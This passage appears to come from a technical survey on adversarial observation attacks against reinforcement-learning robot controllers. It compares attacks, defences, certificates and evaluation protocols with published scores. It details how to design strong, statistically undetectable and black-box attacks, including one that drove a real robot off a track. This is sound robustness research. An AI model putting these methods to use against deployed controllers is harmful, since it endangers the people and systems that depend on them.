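The share also determines how cautious the agent becomes. In the earlier example, the cliff road is worth 6 without an attack and 0 under the strongest one, while the inland road is worth 4.8 and 4.5. If the attack always takes as much as the rule allows, then at $\alpha = 0.6$ the cliff road is worth 3.6 and the inland road 4.68, so the agent should drive inland. At $\alpha = 0.9$, the values are 5.4 and 4.77, so the cliff road is better. The two roads are worth the same at $\alpha \approx 0.79$.

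Neither of the two reference values is known for a real robot, so the method estimates them with a slowly updated copy of the victim. An ordinary gradient attack chooses the direction of each perturbation. A learned network predicts the victim's return for 40 possible strengths, and the method finds the largest strength that preserves the required share. It then draws the actual strength from a distribution based on that limit, so training also includes some weaker and stronger attacks. The method learns only the strength of the attack, whereas ATLA learns the whole perturbation.

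The experiments start from a SAC agent already trained on HalfCheetah and continue for 30 million steps, with three runs per setting. Agents trained at one fixed strength did well only near that strength. Training at random strengths gave broader protection, but $\alpha = 0.6$ gave higher scores both without an attack and at every attack strength tested. Values of $\alpha$ between 0.3 and 0.7 worked fairly well.

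This is promising for reducing lost performance, since other defences reduce performance most on HalfCheetah. But it is only one robot, and the scores aren't comparable with those in the tables above because the budget limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation. The main tests also use the same kind of gradient attack as the training. An agent that has adapted to that attack could still fail against an attacker that plans ahead, as the PPO agents trained on gradient attacks did.

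## What does a score under a learned attack show about robustness?

A score under attack depends on which attackers the tester tried, whereas the worst case covers every permitted attacker, including those that nobody has thought of. Let $V^\pi_\nu$ be the return that victim $\pi$ can expect against attacker $\nu$. For any attacker that keeps to the budget,

$$\tilde{V} = \min_{\nu'} V^\pi_{\nu'} \le V^\pi_\nu$$

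so each attack sets an upper limit on the victim's worst-case return. A stronger attack lowers the limit and a weaker one leaves it where it was. A low score proves that the victim is weak, because an attack that achieves it exists. A high score may mean that the victim is robust or that the attacker is poor.

In the example of the robot near the drop, the return under the MinQ attack was 0, so a tester who used only MinQ would know that the worst case is 0 or lower. No attack can push the return below −10, because jumping is the only action with a negative reward and it ends the episode. A proven lower limit like this is called a certificate. The true worst case, −8.1, lies between the two limits.

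### How conclusions changed as attacks improved

The table shows the results after *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* added PA-AD to the earlier tests of defended robots. "ATLA" here means its strongest version, which has a memory and the smoothness penalty. Each score is an average over 50 episodes.

| Task | Defence | No attack | RS | End-to-end | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | SA-PPO | 3705 | 1130 | 1076 | 856 |
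| Hopper | ATLA | 3291 | 2244 | 1772 | 1232 |
| Hopper | PA-ATLA | 3449 | 3002 | 1529 | 2521 |
| Walker2d | SA-PPO | 4487 | 3808 | 2908 | 1042 |
| Walker2d | ATLA | 3842 | 3239 | 3663 | 1224 |
| Walker2d | PA-ATLA | 4178 | 3966 | 3450 | 2248 |
| HalfCheetah | SA-PPO | 3632 | 3283 | 3028 | 2512 |
| HalfCheetah | ATLA | 6157 | 4806 | 5058 | 2576 |
| HalfCheetah | PA-ATLA | 6289 | 5226 | 4872 | 3840 |
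| Ant | SA-PPO | 4292 | 3412 | 2511 | −1296 |
| Ant | ATLA | 5359 | 4136 | 3765 | 220 |
| Ant | PA-ATLA | 5469 | 4124 | 3694 | 2986 |

On Ant, the same SA-PPO agent scored 3412 points under RS and 2511 under the end-to-end attack, but walked backwards under PA-AD. The same ATLA agent kept 70% of its unattacked score under the end-to-end attack and 4% under PA-AD.

Comparisons between defences also changed with the attack. On HalfCheetah, ATLA led SA-PPO by 2030 points under the end-to-end attack but by only 64 points under PA-AD, well within the noise.

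PA-ATLA held up best, with 2986 points on Ant, but it had trained against PA-AD. On Hopper, it scored 1529 points under the end-to-end attack, compared with 2521 under PA-AD. Testing with PA-AD alone would have put PA-ATLA 1289 points ahead of ATLA there, but the lead is 297 if we compare each agent's lowest score.

A newer attack isn't always stronger than an older one. RS reduced the Walker2d ATLA agent's score to 3239, while the newer end-to-end attack reduced it only to 3663.

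Nakanishi and colleagues provide a larger sample. They tested ten training methods on each of the four robots with the same set of attacks, and their results show which attack gave each of the 40 agents its lowest score.

| Attack | Agents for which it gave the lowest score |
|---|---|
| PA-AD, trained with SAC | 12 |
| End-to-end, trained with SAC | 9 |
| End-to-end, trained with PPO | 9 |
| MinQ | 7 |
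| RS | 2 |
| PA-AD, trained with PPO | 1 |

No single attack was the strongest against even a third of the agents. Hand-designed gradient attacks gave the lowest score for nine agents, so testing with only learned attacks would have overestimated their robustness.

### Why an average over attacks is not a worst case

Sun and colleagues call an agent the most robust if it has the highest average score over five attacks: random noise, MAD, RS, end-to-end and PA-AD. This is the expected score if the attacker picks one of the five at random, but an attacker who has tried them all would pick the most effective. SA-PPO's average on Ant is 2855, about two-thirds of its undisturbed score, even though one of the attacks makes it move backwards.

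The average also depends on how many weak attacks the tester includes. On Walker2d, SA-PPO averages 3259 and ATLA 3178, but without random noise, which hardly counts as an attack, SA-PPO averages 2857 and ATLA 2991. On HalfCheetah, ATLA's average is 1666 points higher than SA-PPO's, although their lowest scores are almost the same. The main conclusion is the same under either measure, because PA-ATLA has the highest average and the highest minimum on all four robots.

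Expressing the loss as a share of the undisturbed score can change the ranking again. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) reports this share next to the lowest score. Its Walker2d agent with the smoothness penalty fell from 4875 to 997 under PA-AD, a loss of 79.5%. On HalfCheetah in the table above, SA-PPO loses 31% and ATLA loses 58%, but both end at about 2,500 points because ATLA starts with a higher score. A robot that never moves would lose nothing, so the share means little without the scores.

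### The protocol of 2021

Robustness varies between training runs, even with identical settings, and between attackers. Zhang and colleagues designed their test with both in mind.

1. Train 21 agents with the same method and settings.
2. Attack all of them with random noise, the critic attack, MAD and RS, and note each agent's lowest score.
3. Rank the agents by that score and keep the median one.
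4. Train 100 to 200 end-to-end attackers against this agent, each with different settings.
5. Run each attack for 50 episodes and report the lowest average.

The settings in the fourth step are the learning rates of the attack network and its value network, whether these rates decline during training, and the size of the exploration bonus.

Reporting the median agent prevents a lucky training run from making a method look good. But the ranking uses only the weaker attacks, so the median agent under RS may not be the median under a learned attack. The "±" in the published tables is the spread over episodes for one agent, so it doesn't measure how much agents trained in the same way differ.

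The same defence can appear much more robust in one study than in another. Sun and colleagues used PA-AD to reduce the ATLA agent's score on Ant to 220. Nakanishi and colleagues retrained ATLA with the published settings, chose the median of eight agents, and found a lowest score of 2408 under a wider set of attacks. SA-PPO's score was −1296 in the first study and 3196 in the second, though the later agent also had a memory, which may explain part of the gap. SA-PPO went from the worst of the three defences on Ant to the best. Differences between training runs could explain these results, as could attackers that failed in the second study, and the scores alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

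The 2021 protocol may favour one defence over another. To set the weight of SA-PPO's penalty, Zhang and colleagues trained 21 agents for each candidate value and chose the value whose median agent had the highest minimum score across all the attacks. They then used the same attacks in the final test, so some of SA-PPO's score may reflect a good match with those attacks rather than general robustness.

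The attackers' learning rates were also searched over different ranges for different agents. Each range ran from 0.3 to 3 times a baseline, which was the learning rates of the attacker used in training for ATLA agents and the victim's own learning rates for other agents. For Ant, this means policy learning rates of 0.000003 to 0.00003 against the memoryless ATLA agent and 0.000015 to 0.00015 against SA-PPO. Nobody has shown that this difference affected the results.

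Zhang and colleagues write that the strongest of these hundreds of attackers determines an agent's true robustness. PA-AD later lowered their best Ant agent's score by another 3545 points, so on that robot the search had missed most of the damage an attacker could do.

### When a failed attacker looks like a robust victim

A victim can score high under a learned attack because it is robust or because the attacker was trained badly, and the score alone does not show which. In the clearest case, an SA-PPO agent for Walker2d kept more than 3,900 points against attackers trained with PPO but only 281 against one trained with SAC. Nakanishi and colleagues did about 70 training runs for the PPO attackers and only four for each kind of SAC attacker.

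This agent ranks last among the five PPO-based methods on Walker2d, at about the level of the undefended agent, but it would have ranked first, with a lowest score of 3967, if the SAC attackers had been left out. Its standard deviation of 898 over 20 episodes is what we would expect if it walked normally in one episode, scoring about 4,200 points, and fell almost immediately in the other 19.

A victim's smoothness may keep the attacker from learning. A smooth victim barely reacts to random perturbations, so early in training the attacker gets about the same reward whatever it tries. Perturbations that make the robot fall are rare, and PPO may not encounter them often enough to learn from them, while SAC can reuse each one many times.

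SAC doesn't always produce the stronger attack, though. The undefended PPO agent for Hopper scored 2828 against the end-to-end attacker trained with SAC, but only 871 against the one trained with PPO.

A large number of attackers is no guarantee either. In Sun and colleagues' experiment on an undefended Walker2d agent, only one of 216 combinations of settings gave a strong end-to-end attacker. If a tester draws combinations at random and each has a chance of 1 in 216 of working, the probability that 100 attempts all fail is

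$$\left(\frac{215}{216}\right)^{100} \approx 0.63$$

and even 200 attempts would fail 40% of the time. With PA-AD, ten attempts would usually be enough. "100 attackers" therefore describes a thorough search with one method and a poor search with another.

Some published scores show that an attack failed. An attacker can always leave the victim's observations unchanged, so an optimal attack never raises the expected return. But the critic attack raised the memoryless ATLA agent's score on Hopper from 2559 to 3497, and random noise raised SA-PPO's score on Ant from 4292 to 4986. Both increases are more than five standard errors. The scores under these attacks show only that the worst-case score is no higher than the undisturbed score.

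A learned attack is also suspect if it does less damage than random noise or any hand-designed attack with the same budget, or if the victim scores higher when the attack's budget grows. An attack can pass all these checks and still be far from optimal. The PPO-trained PA-AD attack on the Walker2d agent would have passed them, and it left the agent with a score of 3967, lower than under any of the hand-designed attacks.

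### The noise in a minimum

Keeping the lowest of many average scores creates an error in the other direction, making the attack look stronger than it is. Each average comes from a limited number of episodes, so the lowest one is likely to reflect luck as well as the attacker's strength.

The ATLA agent with a memory and the penalty scored 1772 on Hopper under the best end-to-end attacker, with a standard deviation of 802. Over 50 episodes, that gives a standard error of 113. If 100 attackers were all equally strong, the lowest of their average scores would typically be about 2.5 standard errors, or 284 points, below the victim's true average. Real attackers differ in strength, which makes this error smaller. The error is also very small if the victim fails the same way every time. For the undefended Hopper agent, which has a standard deviation of 9, the same calculation gives 3 points.

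An attack score is an upper limit on the victim's worst-case return only up to sampling error, so the lowest average could in principle fall below the true worst case. An easy remedy is to pick the strongest attacker with one set of episodes and measure its score on a fresh set.

The error from a missed attack can be far larger than the noise, as the drop of 3545 points on Ant shows. But noise still matters for the many published leads of only a few hundred points. On Walker2d, Nakanishi and colleagues' ATLA agent has a lowest score of 2359 with a standard deviation of 1721 over 20 episodes, which gives a standard error of 385.

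### What certificates prove

A certificate gives a lower bound on the worst case. The bound doesn't depend on finding a strong attack, because its proof covers every attacker within a stated budget. The three main kinds of certificate differ in what they guarantee and how they define the budget.

Convex relaxation gives a guarantee for one state at a time. It computes lower and upper bounds on each output of the victim's network over all observations in $B(s)$. If the lower bound for a DQN agent's preferred action is above the upper bounds for all other actions, no permitted observation can change the agent's choice in that state. If this holds at every step of an undisturbed episode, an attacker can't change the first action, so the agent reaches the same second state, and the same argument applies at each later step. The certified score and the score under any attack then both equal the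 undisturbed score.

One uncertified step breaks this chain, because the attacker might use it to lead the agent into states that the test didn't cover. Certifying 99% of an agent's steps therefore doesn't guarantee 99% of its return.

The limits can also be much too wide. If two units in a network both output the reported distance to a wall, and a third subtracts one from the other, the result is always zero. Interval arithmetic, the simplest method, treats the two units as independent, so if the distance lies between 1.9 and 2.1 metres, it puts the result between −0.2 and 0.2. These errors accumulate from layer to layer. Tighter relaxations track how units depend on each other, but need more computation.

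Some defences use these limits in training. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) describes one called Radial, which replaces the current policy in the training loss with a worst-case policy derived from the limits. This training makes the agent easier to certify, but certification still requires a proof for the trained agent.

For robots, a relaxation can bound how far a false reading moves a motor command, but almost any false reading moves it a little. Guaranteeing a return would require following all those small changes through the physics of a whole episode. Agents with an LSTM for memory are among the hardest to certify, because convex relaxations of an LSTM require a lot of computation. Zhang and colleagues instead used a gradient search for the smoothness penalty on their LSTM agents, which were their most robust.

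Policy smoothing guarantees the return of a whole episode. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, add random noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every observation before the agent sees it. The budget $B$ limits the Euclidean length of all the attacker's perturbations in the episode taken together. If the agent reaches a certain score with probability $p$ when nobody attacks, then under any such attack it still reaches that score with probability at least

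$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - B/\sigma\big)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. For $p = 0.99$, the guarantee is 91% if $B = \sigma$ and 25% if $B = 3\sigma$. Combining the guarantees for many score thresholds gives a lower limit on the average score.

The proof works because a small shift is hard to detect in noise. If an attack made the agent fail much more often, checking whether it failed would be a good test of whether the noise had been shifted. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, bounds how good any such test can be. The classical lemma doesn't allow for an attacker that reacts to what has happened so far in an episode, and Kumar and colleagues' main contribution is to extend it to this case. The guarantee therefore covers learned attackers with a memory.

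Its budget is very small compared with those in the robot experiments. An attacker on Hopper may change 11 numbers by 0.075 each on up to 1,000 steps, for a total length of $0.075 \times \sqrt{11{,}000} \approx 7.9$. Keeping $B/\sigma$ at 1 would require noise with a standard deviation of 7.9 on observations whose own standard deviation is about 1, which would leave the robot practically blind. With a more tolerable $\sigma$ of 0.5, the same guarantee covers an attacker who changes every number by about 0.005, a sixteenth of the usual budget.

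*CROP* (2022), by Fan Wu and colleagues (not the group behind the survey), also uses noise, but one of its methods starts from single decisions. It averages the Q values over many noisy copies of the observation. The averaged values change only slowly with the input, which gives a radius within which the preferred action can't change:

$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big[\Phi^{-1}(q_1) - \Phi^{-1}(q_2)\big]$$

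Here $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the two highest averaged Q values, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. If they are 0.7 and 0.6 and $\sigma$ is 0.1, the radius is 0.014 in Euclidean length. Changing all 28,224 numbers in an Atari input by one grey level gives a change of length 0.66, nearly 50 times the radius.

To get from actions to a return, *CROP* follows every action the attacker might still be able to trigger and takes the lowest total reward. This needs a simulator whose transitions can be repeated exactly. The number of paths also grows fast, with two possible actions at each of 20 steps giving about a million.

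Both smoothing methods certify an agent that acts on noisy or averaged inputs. The attack scores in the tables are for unsmoothed agents, so subtracting the certified values from them would be a mistake. To measure the gap fairly, one would have to attack the smoothed agent within the certified budget. For the robots at their usual budgets, almost all the useful information still comes from attacks.

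### Which attacks recent papers use

Nakanishi and colleagues' 2025 evaluation is among the broadest, with both learned attacks, two training algorithms for each and several gradient attacks. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, from the same year, uses random noise, the critic attack, MAD, RS and both learned attacks. Its Walker2d agent with the smoothness penalty scored 3356 points under the end-to-end attack and 2775 under RS, so the end-to-end attack was the weaker of the two. Only PA-AD lowered the score to 997.

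Other recent work, including the 2026 benchmark by Mohan and colleagues and the main tests of reward-preserving training, uses only gradient attacks. Scores from these tests are still upper limits on the worst-case score, but the results on Ant suggest that these limits may be thousands of points too high.

An attack's name doesn't fully specify its strength. The strength of PA-AD, for example, depends on how many steps its actor takes to search for a perturbation. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* describes the version used for training as a targeted FGSM attack, which takes one gradient step, whereas Sun and colleagues used 30 steps against hardened Atari agents.

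The attack budget can also differ, even when two papers both use $\varepsilon = 0.15$. Nakanishi and colleagues scale each attack by statistics from the victim's own training. If a joint's speed has a standard deviation of 2 radians per second in a fast runner and 1 in a slow one, the attacker can falsify the reading by up to 0.3 radians per second for the fast runner and 0.15 for the slow one. An agent that learns to move cautiously may therefore face a smaller disturbance in physical units.

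These problems suggest what a paper should report for each defended agent:

1. The budget, the scaling behind it, and the physical size of the largest permitted change.
2. Scores under random noise, at least one strong gradient attack, the end-to-end attack and PA-AD, with the learned attackers trained by two different algorithms. If the victim has a Q function, MinQ belongs in the set.
3. The number of attackers, their training steps and the settings searched, with equal effort for every defence. A plot of the lowest score against the number of attackers would show whether it was still falling when the search stopped.
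4. Whether the attacker has a memory (it needs one if the victim does) and how many gradient steps the actor takes.
5. The lowest score over all attacks, measured on fresh episodes, next to the undisturbed score.
6. The spread between independently trained agents, and the rule for choosing the one in the table.
7. At least one attack that played no part in choosing the defence's settings.
8. For a certificate, the agent it covers, the way it measures distance, and whether the budget applies to a step or an episode.

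Doing both the third and sixth items takes a lot of compute, because training 70 attackers against each of eight agents means 560 runs per method and robot. This is presumably why both studies with large searches either used learned attackers only on the median agent or reported only that agent's results. A compromise with fewer runs would be to use the gradient attacks on every agent but train attackers against only the median and weakest agents. If the two agents' scores under the learned attacks were far apart, the median agent's score would poorly predict that of the next agent trained with the same method.

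## What changes when the attacker has other limits or other aims?

Nearly all the scores so far come from one kind of attacker, which can use its full budget at every step, tries to lower the victim's return, and can either train against the victim or read the victim's network. Each assumption concerns a specific part of the adversary's MDP, and a real attacker may not satisfy any of them.

### Memory in the attacker's state

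An attacker facing a victim with memory has to track that memory, $m$, as well as the true state. For the car that averages its last two position readings, $m$ is just the previous reading. As McMahan and colleagues define the enlarged problem, showing $\hat{s}$ in true state $s$ leads to the next state $s'$ and the next memory with probability

$$\hat{p}\big((s',\hat{s})\,\big|\,(s,m),\hat{s}\big) = \sum_a \pi(a|m,\hat{s})\,p(s'|s,a)$$

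A false reading affects both the current action and the next one, because the agent remembers it. Suppose the budget is 2 metres. If the last reading was true, a shift of 2 metres to the right moves the average of the two readings by only 1 metre. If the last reading was already 2 metres too far right, the same shift moves the average by the full 2 metres. A shift to the left would cancel the earlier one, so an attacker that alternates between sides achieves nothing.

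Reinforcement learning can still solve the enlarged problem. The computation needed still has a polynomial bound, but the bound now depends on the size of the victim's policy written as a table with a row for every possible memory. For a victim with an LSTM, whose memory is a list of continuous numbers, that table would be infinite.

### Perturbations that must change slowly

The standard attacker may reverse its perturbation completely from one step to the next. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, compare this to wind that blows hard to the southeast at one moment and to the northwest at the next. They add a second limit, $\bar{\varepsilon}$, on how much the perturbation may change between steps:

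$$\|\delta_t\| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{and} \quad \|\delta_t - \delta_{t-1}\| \le \bar{\varepsilon}, \qquad \text{where } \delta_t = \hat{s}_t - s_t$$

They usually set $\bar{\varepsilon}$ to a fifth of $\varepsilon$, so an attacker needs at least ten steps to go from a full shift in one direction to a full shift in the other. If $\bar{\varepsilon}$ is at least $2\varepsilon$, the second limit has no effect. The perturbations allowed at each step now depend on the previous perturbation, so the attacker's state includes that perturbation as well as the true state.

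These experiments use PA-AD attackers, trained by reinforcement learning under both limits. One victim is a WocaR-PPO agent, trained by the earlier defence that estimates the worst case without an attacker. It kept its balance under the standard attack but tended to fall to one side under the coupled one. Liang and colleagues also varied $\bar{\varepsilon}$ and found that the coupled attack hurt this kind of agent most at $\bar{\varepsilon} = 0.02$, and that the agent's score rose as they loosened the limit.

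An optimal attacker cannot do better under a tighter limit, since a looser limit only adds options. The standard attackers used in the ordinary test must therefore have missed an attack that was open to them. The tighter limit, which was meant to make the attacker more realistic, also made that attack easier to find by shrinking the search.

GRAD, the defence from the same paper, stores every victim and attacker it has trained, whereas alternating training (ATLA) trains the victim against only the latest attacker. In each round, GRAD computes a Nash equilibrium, which is a mixture of the stored victims and a mixture of the stored attackers such that neither side would gain by changing its own mixture. It then trains a new victim against the attackers' mixture and a new attacker against the victims' mixture, and adds both to the store. This makes the victim less likely to lose its resistance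 to old attacks as it adapts to new ones. Liang and colleagues prove that the process approaches an equilibrium if episodes have a fixed length and the number of actions is finite, so the proof doesn't cover robots with continuous motor commands.

Under coupled observation attacks, GRAD scored 45% more than the strongest earlier defence, averaged over the tasks. The table gives scores for a variant in which the coupling limit applies to the average of the last ten perturbations.

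| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PA-ATLA | 2334 | 2137 | 3669 | 2689 | 1573 |
| WocaR-PPO | 2256 | 2619 | 4228 | 3229 | 2017 |
| GRAD | 2869 | 3134 | 4439 | 3617 | 2736 |

GRAD's lead over the better of the other two ranges from 5% on HalfCheetah to 36% on Humanoid. Some of this lead may come from longer training. GRAD trained for 10 million steps on the first three robots and 20 million on the others, whereas the alternating methods trained for 2 to 10 million.

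### Attacks that look normal to the victim

A small $\varepsilon$ is supposed to keep the attack hidden, but it does so only one observation at a time. If a car's reported position jumps back and forth by 2 metres while its reported speed stays constant, each reading is plausible and the sequence is not. Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, therefore limit how far the whole sequence may depart from normal. Let $P_0$ be the probability distribution over everything the victim sees and does in an unattacked episode, and $P_\nu$ the same distribution under attacker $\nu$. The attacker minimizes the victim's return subject to

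$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_0\,\|\,P_\nu) \le k$$

where $k$ sets how detectable the attack may be. At $k = 0$ the two distributions are identical, and no statistical test can do better than guessing. The attacker's state must now contain everything the victim has seen and done, because the victim could be testing the whole record.

Their smallest example has two starting states, with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3. The victim sees the state, acts once and gets a reward. Its expected return is 1 without an attack. An unrestricted attacker always reports the wrong state and lowers the return to 0. But the victim then sees the rarer state twice as often as it should, and after 20 episodes the states it has seen would typically be about 100 times as likely under the attack as without it.

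The undetectable attacker always misreports the rarer state and misreports the more common one half the time. The victim then sees the rarer state in 1/3 of episodes, as usual, and its return is 1/6. (Rewards of 2 and 0.5 for the right action in the rarer and the more common state, and 0 for a wrong action, would fit all three figures.) The attacker has to choose at random in the more common state, although randomness never helps an attacker in the standard problem. The attack also depends on randomness in the environment. If the starting state and every transition were certain, each state could be predicted from the victim's earlier actions, so any false report would be detectable.

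Franzmeyer and colleagues train their attackers by reinforcement learning. Training alternates between updating the attack to minimize $\mathbb{E}[G] + \lambda\,(D_{\mathrm{KL}} - k)$ and adjusting the weight $\lambda$, which rises while the attack is too conspicuous ($D_{\mathrm{KL}} > k$) and falls when $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is below $k$. They report that these attacks were much harder to detect than earlier ones, both for automated detectors and for the participants in a small study.

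An undetectable attack may change a single observation by far more than $\varepsilon$, as in the example, where the attacker swaps one state for another. Undetectable attacks are therefore not a subset of standard ones, and an agent's good score against attacks within a small budget is little evidence that it can withstand undetectable ones.

### Breaking a safety limit

Some agents have a second objective besides reward. In safe reinforcement learning, each step also has a cost $c(s,a,s')$, such as 1 for every step above the speed limit. Training maximizes the return while keeping the expected total cost below a limit $d$. An attacker who wants to cause violations replaces the negated reward with this cost:

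$$\hat{r}_c(s,\hat{s}) = \sum_a \pi(a|\hat{s}) \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,c(s,a,s')$$

Nothing else in the adversary's MDP changes, so an optimal attacker still exists under the same conditions, but it can behave very differently. An attacker that minimizes return might make a car stop, so that the car loses all its reward but breaks no speed limit. An attacker that maximizes cost might report too low a speed, so that the car accelerates and arrives early.

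Return and cost can rise together. If the victim already has the highest return possible within the limit $d$, any attack that raises its return further must push its cost over $d$, because otherwise training could have found that behaviour itself. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jiang and Kong, 2026) reports that a 2023 paper by Liu and colleagues on safe agents under observation attacks explained this effect in theory and introduced two attacks, max-cost and max-reward. Both choose each perturbation separately, using the victim's critic for cost or for reward. They resemble MinQ with a different critic, so they presumably also fail to account for later attacks.

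Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, measured the victim's return and cost under their own attack. In a driving simulator, the return fell 4%, from 256.5 without an attack to 246.7 at the largest budget, while the cost rose from 0.01 to 11.93 steps of speeding per episode. In a task where a drone must stay in a corridor and below a speed limit, a larger budget raised the cost from 8.68 to 256.14 and the return from 829 to 964. A tester who looked only at the drone's return would have concluded that the attack grew weaker.

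Total cost can also understate the damage from an attack, because a drone stops adding violations once it crashes. In another drone task, larger budgets raised violations per step from 0.092 to 0.264, but total cost fell because the share of episodes that ended early rose from 4% to 94%. An attacker trained on total cost might therefore learn to keep the drone in the air. In a test on a real robot, Fan and colleagues removed that incentive by counting every step after the robot left the track as a violation.

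### Imposing a chosen behaviour

An attacker may also want the victim to follow a particular policy $\pi^\dagger$. McMahan and colleagues express this aim as a reward of 1 whenever the victim's action matches $\pi^\dagger(s)$ and 0 otherwise. Planning and reinforcement learning both work as before. Tretschk and colleagues' Pong attacker had a similar aim, but its reward depended on where the ball landed instead of on the victim's actions.

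The choice between a matching reward and an outcome reward matters when the attacker cannot trigger every action it wants. The matching reward gives every action the same weight, so an attacker might learn to match nine harmless turns and miss the harmful one at the junction. Rewarding the outcome avoids this, but it gives the attacker less frequent feedback.

In a 2026 paper, Yamabe, Fukuchi and Sakuma define the attack's target using recordings of the behaviour the attacker wants. According to Fan and colleagues, the attack learns a policy for choosing perturbations and doesn't need the victim's network, but the victim has to take part in the training.

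### An attacker with only recordings

Fan and colleagues' attacker prepares without interacting with the victim. It has recordings of 20 safe episodes and a simulator of the same task, but it has no access to the victim's network and doesn't know the safety rules.

The attacker estimates each unknown part of the adversary's MDP. It learns the transitions from the recordings. In place of the cost, it learns a score that separates the states in the recordings from those visited by an agent still learning the task. That agent also stands in for the victim. Reinforcement learning trains the stand-in but not the attack. The attacker instead uses gradients through the three estimates to choose each perturbation, considering only its effect on the next state.

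On four simulated tasks with cars and drones, the average cost per episode was at most 1.14 without this attack and between 55 and 257 with it, at the largest budgets tested. An episode lasts at most 300 steps, and each step adds at most 1 to the cost. The attack was tested at three budgets on each of these tasks and on the driving simulator, and it did more damage than random noise in 12 of the 15 cases. The exceptions were at the smaller budgets on two tasks.

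In 7 cases it also beat both max-cost and max-reward, which had access to the victim's own critics. Extra information can't harm an optimal attacker, which can always ignore it, so these results show how far the two critic-based attacks were from the worst case.

The recordings can come from an agent other than the victim. The researchers tested this on 11 pairs of independently trained agents, using recordings of one to attack the other. The median cost was 1.03 times that obtained with the victim's own recordings. Keeping a controller's network secret is therefore weak protection if recordings of any safe agent for the same task are public.

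The attack drove a small wheeled robot off an indoor track in 17 of 19 runs. The robot stayed on the track in all 20 unattacked runs from the same sessions and in all 5 runs with random noise. The samples are small, but the difference is too large to be explained by chance. The attack changed the numbers that the robot's software had computed from the camera image, so an attacker would have to break into that software.

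### Several victims at once

When the victim is a team of agents, the attacker must also choose which of them to deceive. McMahan and colleagues point out that the attacker can treat a team with frozen policies as a single victim whose action is the list of its members' actions. The theory carries over unchanged, but the search grows quickly with the size of the team. Six agents with five actions each, for example, have 15,625 joint actions.

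Zhu and colleagues study teams that have a safety limit, where the attacker may alter the observations of only $m$ members. Their MinMax attack first picks harmful target actions for these members together, then looks for observations that bring each member's action close to its target. PA-AD splits the attack into the same two steps, but it uses a learned director to pick the targets, while MinMax uses a fixed rule. MinMax needs access to the whole team's networks and chooses each perturbation separately, without reinforcement learning.

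To pick the targets, MinMax assumes that the other members will try to limit the damage. If $a_M$ are the actions of the deceived members, $a_U$ those of the others, and $Q_c$ the team's critic for cost, it solves

$$\max_{a_M}\ \min_{\nu}\ Q_c(s,\ a_M,\ a_U + \nu)$$

where $\nu$ is a small change in the others' actions. A second version uses the critic for reward.

An exact solution of the adversary's MDP wouldn't need the inner minimum. The other members have frozen policies and receive true observations, so they can't respond to a deception until the next step, and the transition probabilities already include those later responses. The minimum is better understood as a correction for a one-step attack that would otherwise ignore those responses.

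The table shows the total cost per episode on a simulated robot-hand task for six agents, three of them deceived. Each of the four rows covers one method of safe training.

| Victim | No attack | Random | MAD | Max-cost | Max-reward | MinMax, reward critic | MinMax, cost critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACPO | 66.1 | 128.8 | 97.6 | 122.6 | 117.9 | 122.5 | 129.8 |
| MAPPO-Lag | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 18.6 | 9.4 | 12.9 | 21.4 |
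| WCMASAC | 7.2 | 8.1 | 16.2 | 20.8 | 15.8 | 23.6 | 26.3 |
| HASAC-Lag | 26.9 | 46.9 | 39.7 | 42.2 | 46.7 | 50.1 | 46.8 |

One version of MinMax has the highest cost in every row, but random noise comes within 1 point of it on MACPO and within about 3 on HASAC-Lag. Both leads are too small to mean much, given standard deviations of 12 to 46 for these scores. The attacks differ more clearly in their effect on reward. Random noise lowered it for all four teams, while max-reward and the reward version of MinMax raised it for all four, by up to 8%. MAPPO-Lag is the best example of why the aim of the attack matters, because random noise and MAD caused no violations there.

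Zhu and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the extra cost that grows with the square of the number of deceived members, $m$, but only linearly with the budget, $\varepsilon$. They suggest that deceiving more members may therefore do more harm than increasing the budget. An upper limit can't establish that, and the measured cost seems to grow more slowly than $m^2$. On WCMASAC, the cost version of MinMax added 6.0, 11.6 and 19.1 to the cost with one, two and three deceived members, whereas quadratic growth would have given 6, 24 and 54. The attack also did not always get stronger with a larger budget, so it is not optimal.

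The experimenters picked the deceived members at random. A real attacker would deliberately choose one of the 20 possible groups of three from the six members, so the worst case is probably higher than these averages.

### Is the worst-case attacker too strong?

Critics of the standard formulation say that no real disturbance finds the most harmful error at every step, and that preparing for one makes agents too timid. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* shows this on a small board with one rewarded goal and several cells that end the game with a penalty. A method that plans for the worst case becomes so cautious that it avoids the path to the goal. A milder version, which leaves 30% of the gap between normal and worst-case value within reach, gets there. (The attacker on this board changes the effects of the agent's moves, not its observations.)

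The usual reply is that the worst case covers everything milder. If every attacker in a restricted class $N'$ also belongs to the full class $N$, then

$$\min_{\nu \in N'} V^\pi_\nu \ \ge\ \min_{\nu \in N} V^\pi_\nu$$

A victim that gets a return of 3000 against the strongest standard attacker will get at least 3000 against any slowly changing perturbation within the same budget, so the tester doesn't have to know which kind will occur.

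This holds for the true minimum, but a learned attack gives only an upper limit on that minimum. The agent that did worse under a tighter coupling limit is one example, and the safe agents of Fan and colleagues are another. Some of these had trained against max-cost attacks, which use the victim's own critic. Under the attack built from recordings, with a budget of 0.10, such an agent had a cost of 108 on the drone-corridor task, compared with 66 for an undefended agent. On one of the car tasks, the same training reduced the cost from 97 to 65. Each figure comes from a single trained agent, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but training against an attacker with more information didn't guarantee safety against one with less.

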